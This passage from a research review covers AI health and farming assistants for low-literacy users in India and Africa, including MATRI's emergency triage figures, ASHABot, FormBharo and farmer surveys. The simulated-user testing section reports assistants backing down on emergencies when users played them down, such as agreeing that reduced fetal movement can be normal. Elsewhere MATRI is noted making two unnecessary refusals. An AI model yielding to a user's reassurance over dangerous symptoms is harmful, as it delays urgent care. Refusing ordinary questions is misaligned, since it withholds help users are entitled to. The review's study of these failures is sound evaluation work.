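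None of the four cases seems to have appeared in a medical journal, though an American case did, in which a man poisoned himself by replacing table salt with sodium bromide. The Free Press Journal's *US Man Suffers Life-Threatening Poisoning After Following ChatGPT Diet Advice* summarises the doctors' report. Even those doctors did not have the man's conversation with ChatGPT. Reporters linked the 2018 lynchings to WhatsApp in much the same way, by asking people afterwards what they had read. But a conversation with an assistant usually stays in the user's account, and publishing it would show whether the assistant gave the advice, whether it added a warning and what the patient had left out.

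Harmful self-treatment also predates assistants. Telangana Today's *Woman survives severe ill-health from self medication through internet search* (2023) describes a woman near Hyderabad who developed a severe kidney infection after taking antibiotics her father had found through a web search. Four reports among many millions of users can't show whether assistants have made such cases more or less common, and they leave out anyone whom an assistant persuaded to see a doctor in time. On 2 December 2026 the Pharmacy Council of India warned the public not to trust AI's treatment suggestions blindly, as Veena (2026) reported in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi. The council told people to consult a doctor or pharmacist. This advice is more specific than "AI can make mistakes", but it assumes that one is within reach.

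### No test on first-time users

None of the reports describes a patient as new to the internet. A second kidney specialist in Hyderabad said that "even educated patients" were relying on AI. In Deccan Chronicle's *Doctor Warns Against AI Self‑Diagnosis*, a psychiatrist in the city described an IT worker who arrived with a ten-page report from ChatGPT. Cases like these get reported because the patient reaches a large hospital, mentions the chatbot and sees a doctor who talks to journalists. A villager who gives her child the wrong dose on an assistant's advice may do none of these things, so the lack of reports from villages doesn't show that assistants do no harm there.

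No study in this section measured how often first-time internet users in India accept an assistant's wrong answers. Researchers could adapt the ASHA experiment by playing people correct and wrong answers in their own language and correcting the wrong ones at the end, as Wadhwa and colleagues did. If each participant judged one wrong answer and about 60 per cent accepted it, a trial would need roughly 380 people per group to detect a ten-point difference reliably. Many of the WhatsApp experiments recruited more people than this.

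Meta and OpenAI could learn how often their Indian users question a bad answer without running an experiment. They could read the records of a sample of those users, as the makers of the research chatbot WaLLM did with their own records.

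## Safeguards built into assistants for low-literacy users

People who can't check an assistant's answers depend on its developers to prevent bad ones, and many of them can't read a written warning. More than half of the women in the poorest fifth of Indian households cannot read at all, according to survey figures cited in *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026). Developers of health and farming assistants have therefore tried limiting answers to vetted documents, directing emergencies to a person, passing unanswered questions to experts, replacing text with speech, and testing the assistant on simulated users before release. MATRI, a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India, has the most detailed published results on emergencies.

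### How MATRI handles a message

Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, describe an assistant that Carnegie Mellon University built with the health-technology company Nivi, a public-health non-profit and an Indian hospital. It answers questions in English, Hindi and Assamese, and it does not diagnose or prescribe. It processes each message in five steps:

1. Software looks for signs that the message concerns a pregnancy, the weeks after a birth or a newborn. Without any, it assumes a pregnancy.
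2. Fixed rules search for phrases that indicate danger, such as heavy bleeding, a seizure or violence at home. They ignore a phrase if a word such as "no" or "never" comes shortly before it.
3. If no rule applies, the software compares an English translation of the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. It uses the same similarity measure that tiplines use to match rumours. A score of 0.50 counts as an emergency and 0.30 as a need for care that day.
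4. Unless the message is already an emergency, the software finds the most relevant passages in vetted guidelines, and a language model writes an answer from them.
5. The model has to begin its answer with a label for urgency. The software reads the label and can still replace the answer or put a warning above it.

In an emergency, MATRI sends the user only a message written by experts. For suicidal thoughts or domestic violence, the message gives a helpline number. For other emergencies, it tells her to seek emergency care immediately. She has to make the call or the journey herself.

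### What the missed cases mean

The project's experts wrote 150 patient profiles, each marked as an emergency, a same-day case or neither. The team turned them into messages in each of the three languages, which gave 450 test messages.

| | Needed urgent care | Did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| MATRI raised an alarm | 239 | 24 |
| MATRI raised no alarm | 31 | 156 |

MATRI flagged 239 of the 270 urgent cases (88.5 per cent), and 239 of its 263 alarms were correct (90.9 per cent). Of the 31 cases it missed, 27 needed care the same day. Of the 135 immediate emergencies, 117 (87 per cent) got the full emergency message, 14 got the milder same-day advice and four got no alarm. The milder advice could delay care, because a woman with dangerous symptoms who is told to see a doctor today may wait for her husband to come home.

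None of the 45 emergencies in the English test was missed completely, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be about 7 per cent. MATRI missed eight of 90 urgent cases in English, ten in Hindi and 13 in Assamese. This ranking of languages matches the gaps in general assistants, though differences this small could be due to chance.

The rules and the symptom list produced only 103 of the 263 alarms. Even if all of those were correct, they would have caught at most 38 per cent of the urgent cases without the language model's label. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on the model. The developers ran the controlled tests with GPT-4 Turbo, but the version that opened to the public in January 2026 started with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jha and colleagues publish no equivalent test of that version, so its miss rate could be higher or lower.

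### Why alarms are less reliable when emergencies are rare

In the test, 60 per cent of the messages needed urgent care, which is far more than a real service should expect. If *c* is the share of urgent messages, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = 0.885 × *c* ÷ (0.885 × *c* + 0.133 × (1 − *c*)),

where 0.133 is the share of non-urgent test messages that set off a false alarm (24 of 180). The table applies this to 1,000 messages.

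| Urgent messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (as in the test) | 531 | 69 | 53 | 91% |
| 100 | 89 | 11 | 120 | 42% |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 127 | 26% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 132 | 6% |

MATRI performs equally well in every row. Precision falls because non-urgent messages increasingly outnumber urgent ones, and each non-urgent message has the same chance of triggering a false alarm. If only one alarm in 16 were correct, women would soon learn to ignore them, and those who acted on them would usually lose a day's wages or a bus fare for nothing.

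MATRI seems to do much better on real messages than the last row suggests. Jha and colleagues ran it on 781 questions from users of Nivi's older service, and only 17 triggered a prepared message. Three maternal-health experts judged 15 of those 17 decisions correct, including all four emergencies. The other two were unnecessary refusals. The test's false-alarm rate would have produced about 100 false alarms. The non-urgent test cases were probably harder than everyday messages, many of which mention no symptom.

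We can learn much less about missed cases from the real questions, because Jha and colleagues don't report how many of the other 764 should have triggered a warning. Users of the new assistant sent 17,011 substantive messages in their first two weeks. If 1 per cent of them were urgent, which is a guess, and MATRI missed 11.5 per cent of those, about 20 of 170 urgent messages would have got an ordinary answer.

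### Answers only from vetted documents

Restricting an assistant to approved documents should stop it from inventing things, but the documents may not contain the answer, or the software may not find it. Jha and colleagues had another language model grade the correctness of answers to the 781 questions on a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| | Without emergency checks | With emergency checks |
|---|---|---|
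| Without vetted documents | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| With vetted documents | 1.57 | 1.39 |

Documents alone did not help, but combining them with emergency checks gave the best score. One reason documents alone did not help may be that the search often found only part of the relevant guidance. In a separate test with 100 questions, the top five passages included at least one useful passage for 74 questions, but on average only 29 per cent of all the useful passages. For example, advice on a medicine in pregnancy may be in one passage and the exception to it in another. The grades are rough because the grading model's judgements of correctness matched those of clinicians less often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

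The prepared emergency messages had a more basic problem, because at first they existed only in English. The developers prepared translations for the launch.

A chatbot that answers from official documents can still fail when those documents are incomplete or inconsistent. The non-profit Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research built ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for ASHAs in Rajasthan that uses GPT-4 to answer from government manuals and guidelines. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) report in *ASHABot* that the official training manual left the chatbot unable to answer 76 of 197 common questions, so they added documents. In a pilot with 374 questions, staff rated 273 answers accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete and nine wrong. The chatbot answered "I don't know" to the other 75. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent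 doses.

The staff rated 97 per cent of the answers ASHABot gave as accurate. Two doctors who reviewed separate samples rated 94 and 85 per cent as accurate, so people without medical training may overlook some errors. Preventing wrong answers matters with these users because ASHAs accepted more than half of the wrong answers in the trust experiment.

### Unanswered questions go to experts

When ASHABot can't find an answer, it says so and forwards the question to auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training. The software looks for an answer that at least three of them agree on and sends it to the ASHA. After doctors approve it, the answer can also be added to the chatbot's documents. Tiplines already passed difficult messages to fact-checkers in a similar way.

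Ramjee and colleagues gave the chatbot to 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives for 107 days in 2024. It couldn't answer 264 of 1,612 health questions (16 per cent). It sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, about 26 for each unanswered question. They accepted 1,491 requests and sent 788 replies. They reached agreement on only 19 questions, after an average of 59 hours, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the answer elsewhere.

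The rule that three people must agree was one reason replies to ASHAs were slow, and it added work. Without it, though, one nurse-midwife's mistake would have gone out as the official answer. Several nurse-midwives worried about the extra work and about being held responsible. None replied after 5 p.m., so an evening question about a sick baby had to wait. ASHAs trusted the chatbot more because it told them when it had no answer, a benefit that didn't depend on the experts.

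Ramjee, Fulari and colleagues (2024) built CataractBot for patients at an Indian eye hospital. It answers immediately from vetted documents, and hospital staff check every answer afterwards. The study's 55 participants said this checking made them trust it. A wrong answer can still do harm before staff correct it, and the hospital has to pay for the checking.

In the Ghanaian farming service described in *Pezego-HITL* (2026), an agricultural officer verifies the assistant's draft advice. The 36 farmers surveyed strongly agreed that this made them trust the advice more. Most also estimated that the service had saved most of their crop, but nobody measured the harvests.

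Staffing costs grow with the number of users. Stanford's *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging* describes a service run by the non-profit Noora Health, where 20 people handle around 10,000 messages a day in eight languages. That is around 500 each, or about one a minute in an eight-hour day. At that rate, a general assistant with 100 million weekly users would need thousands of staff to send even 1 per cent of its users' questions to experts.

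### Speech instead of text

ASHABot's users sent 1,040 messages by tapping a suggested question, 470 by voice and 251 by typing. The software sometimes transcribed speech incorrectly. It wrote the contraceptive injection Antara as "Anna", and it turned a question about a baby's slow breathing (*saans*) into one about a slow mother-in-law (*saas*). In the second case, the chatbot corrected for the likely mistake and answered the intended question. When it couldn't answer a question, it showed the transcript so that the ASHA could rephrase.

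FormBharo ("fill the form" in Hindi) is a telephone service that enrols mothers in a care programme and requires no reading. The non-profit ARMMAN is piloting it in rural Maharashtra. The caller answers one question at a time. Software transcribes what she says, a language model extracts the relevant detail, and fixed rules check it. For example, a phone number must have ten digits, and a birth date must be in the past. The rules also choose the next question, which another model phrases in natural Hindi and a synthetic voice reads out.

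Dalmia and colleagues tested the components on 960 simulated calls. Five women had recorded the answers in quiet and noisy surroundings, close to and far from the microphone, and at different speeds. The model they chose for extracting details got every form field right with perfect transcripts and 92.5 per cent right with transcripts of the recordings. If a call fills ten fields and errors are independent, about 46 per cent of forms would be free of errors (0.925 to the power of ten). The true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster on difficult names and numbers. Other combinations of models did much worse, and the accuracy of one fell by about 41 percentage points.

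The rules catch a phone number with nine digits but not a wrong one with ten. Reading each answer back would help, but the tests mark down the model that asks the questions if it repeats what the caller said. Dalmia and colleagues acknowledge that a larger launch needs ways to confirm or correct the details. The call also ends if the service repeatedly fails to get a required answer, such as the caller's district, which could shut women with an unfamiliar accent out of the programme unless a health worker follows up. The recorded answers were also tidier than real ones, since callers hesitate, correct themselves and give partial answers.

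### Testing with simulated users

MATRI's 450 test messages each stood alone, but real users argue. A frightened woman may mention bleeding and then insist that it has stopped. To test such exchanges, *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users of three working WhatsApp health assistants: a breathing-exercise programme in India, a diabetes coach in Kenya and a hearing service in South Africa. Local experts checked that the simulated users resembled real ones, including in their dialects, money worries and half-remembered medicines. Each simulated user talked to the assistant for up to ten turns, and a language model then judged the conversation.

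The assistants usually recognised an emergency at first, but often gave way when the user played it down without adding any medical information. The Kenyan assistant agreed with a woman 32 weeks pregnant, whose baby was moving less, that a few small movements "can be normal". It held firm in only two of nine such scenarios before the developers made changes, and in all nine afterwards, including one in which a woman with bleeding gave six successive reasons not to go to hospital.

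Better instructions to the model were not enough, because some of the failures came from the software around it. The Kenyan service could close a conversation when the user said "thanks", even if an emergency was unresolved. Its procedure for involving a clinician sent the user back to the main menu, so when one simulated mother reported voices telling her to harm her baby, her report reached no one. The developers changed the service to keep such conversations open and queue them for a human operator. This goes further than MATRI's written instructions, but it requires staff to handle the queue.

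An Indian assistant decides who can safely join an exercise programme. Its correct decisions rose from 86 to 92 per cent on 43 cases, and the number of patients it wrongly admitted fell from four to none, though a difference this small could be partly luck. MedGemma, a medical model, handled English well but missed important details in mixed Hindi and English, such as "sirf ek hafte se" (only for a week).

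Each round of testing took a few hours, and Mittal and colleagues estimate that doing the same by hand would have taken weeks or months. The later scores are probably too high, because the developers adjusted the assistants in response to the failures and then retested them partly on the same scenarios. One version of the same Claude model played the users and judged the conversations, so it might have missed the same problems in both roles. Two of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the method. The examples of failure are still convincing, because the advice was clearly dangerous.

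### Farmers' own reports

Farming assistants have reached more users than most of the health services, and their developers have asked farmers about the results. The non-profit Digital Green offers FarmerChat in India, Kenya and three other countries, and its *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports more than a million users. In a 2025 survey, 70 per cent of farmers said they had applied FarmerChat's advice within 30 days, and 73 per cent had never used a digital advice service, though they were not necessarily new to the internet.

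*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in Kenya and Bihar with five assistants, including FarmerChat. Callers could ask a question aloud in Hindi or Swahili and hear a reply, in one example within five to eight seconds. In a survey of more than 800 users, satisfaction was well above the usual level for digital farming services. However, 33 per cent found the information hard to understand, and users with less schooling had this problem more often. The share who struggled would probably be larger in an ordinary village, because 30 per cent of those surveyed had a higher qualification, well above the average for small farmers. Half of those who had not used the advice said they lacked the money or couldn't get the supplies.

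Other farming studies measured less. *Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant that sends voice notes and is connected to soil sensors in Pakistan. The study had only five participants, who used the assistant almost daily and changed some decisions, for example by postponing irrigation. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.5 per cent accuracy for an assistant in Hindi and English, but no field results. For comparison with human advice, it cites a survey of callers to India's telephone service for farmers, in which only 57 per cent said the advice had solved their problem.

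### Trials that measured benefits

A survey of users can't show how they would have done without the assistant, but the MATRI team did run a randomised experiment. From 27 February 2026, it assigned about 30,000 people to either the new assistant or Nivi's older question-answering service. Within two weeks, 21.4 per cent of the MATRI group and 20.2 per cent of the other group had sent a substantive message, so nearly four in five people in both groups sent none. But MATRI users kept going for longer, and their group sent 57 per cent more messages per person assigned, including more about symptoms. The experiment didn't measure whether people learned anything, saw a doctor sooner or had healthier babies, and Jha and colleagues say that use does not establish any of these.

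Randomised trials have found benefits from services that resemble these assistants. According to Stanford, Noora Health's messaging service improved mothers' care of themselves and their newborns six weeks after birth, but people rather than a language model handled the replies. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion article, reports more than 15 trials of simpler digital farming advice in eight countries. Pooled results show higher yields, although an early text-message service in India had little effect.

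For language models, the strongest evidence comes from education. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists a trial of 759 Nigerian secondary pupils, some of whom practised English with a chatbot. Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank, who ran the trial, reported in 2025 that English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations after six weeks. The chatbot group worked in after-school sessions with teachers present. The comparison group had no such sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hours.

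| Service | Study | What improved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATRI | randomised, about 30,000 people | use | Jha and colleagues |
| ASHABot | 20 ASHAs, no comparison group | access to answers, by users' accounts | Ramjee and colleagues |
| FormBharo | simulated calls | none tested in the field | Dalmia and colleagues |
| Farming assistants, Kenya and Bihar | survey | satisfaction | Collis and colleagues |
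| Noora Health, staffed by people | randomised | care of mothers and newborns | Stanford |
| Simple digital farming advice | more than 15 randomised trials | crop yields | Devex |
| Chatbot with teachers, Nigeria | randomised, 759 pupils | English scores | De Simone |

Several trials could fill the gap. AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a planned trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages that will measure knowledge, yields and household income. Jalota and Moshfegh (2026) registered *AI-Supported Sexual and Reproductive Health Information and Care-Seeking among Women in India*, which will test whether a private, anonymous assistant changes what women in poor Mumbai communities know and where they seek care, and whether extra support makes a difference. MATRI's developers have ethical approval for a separate trial.
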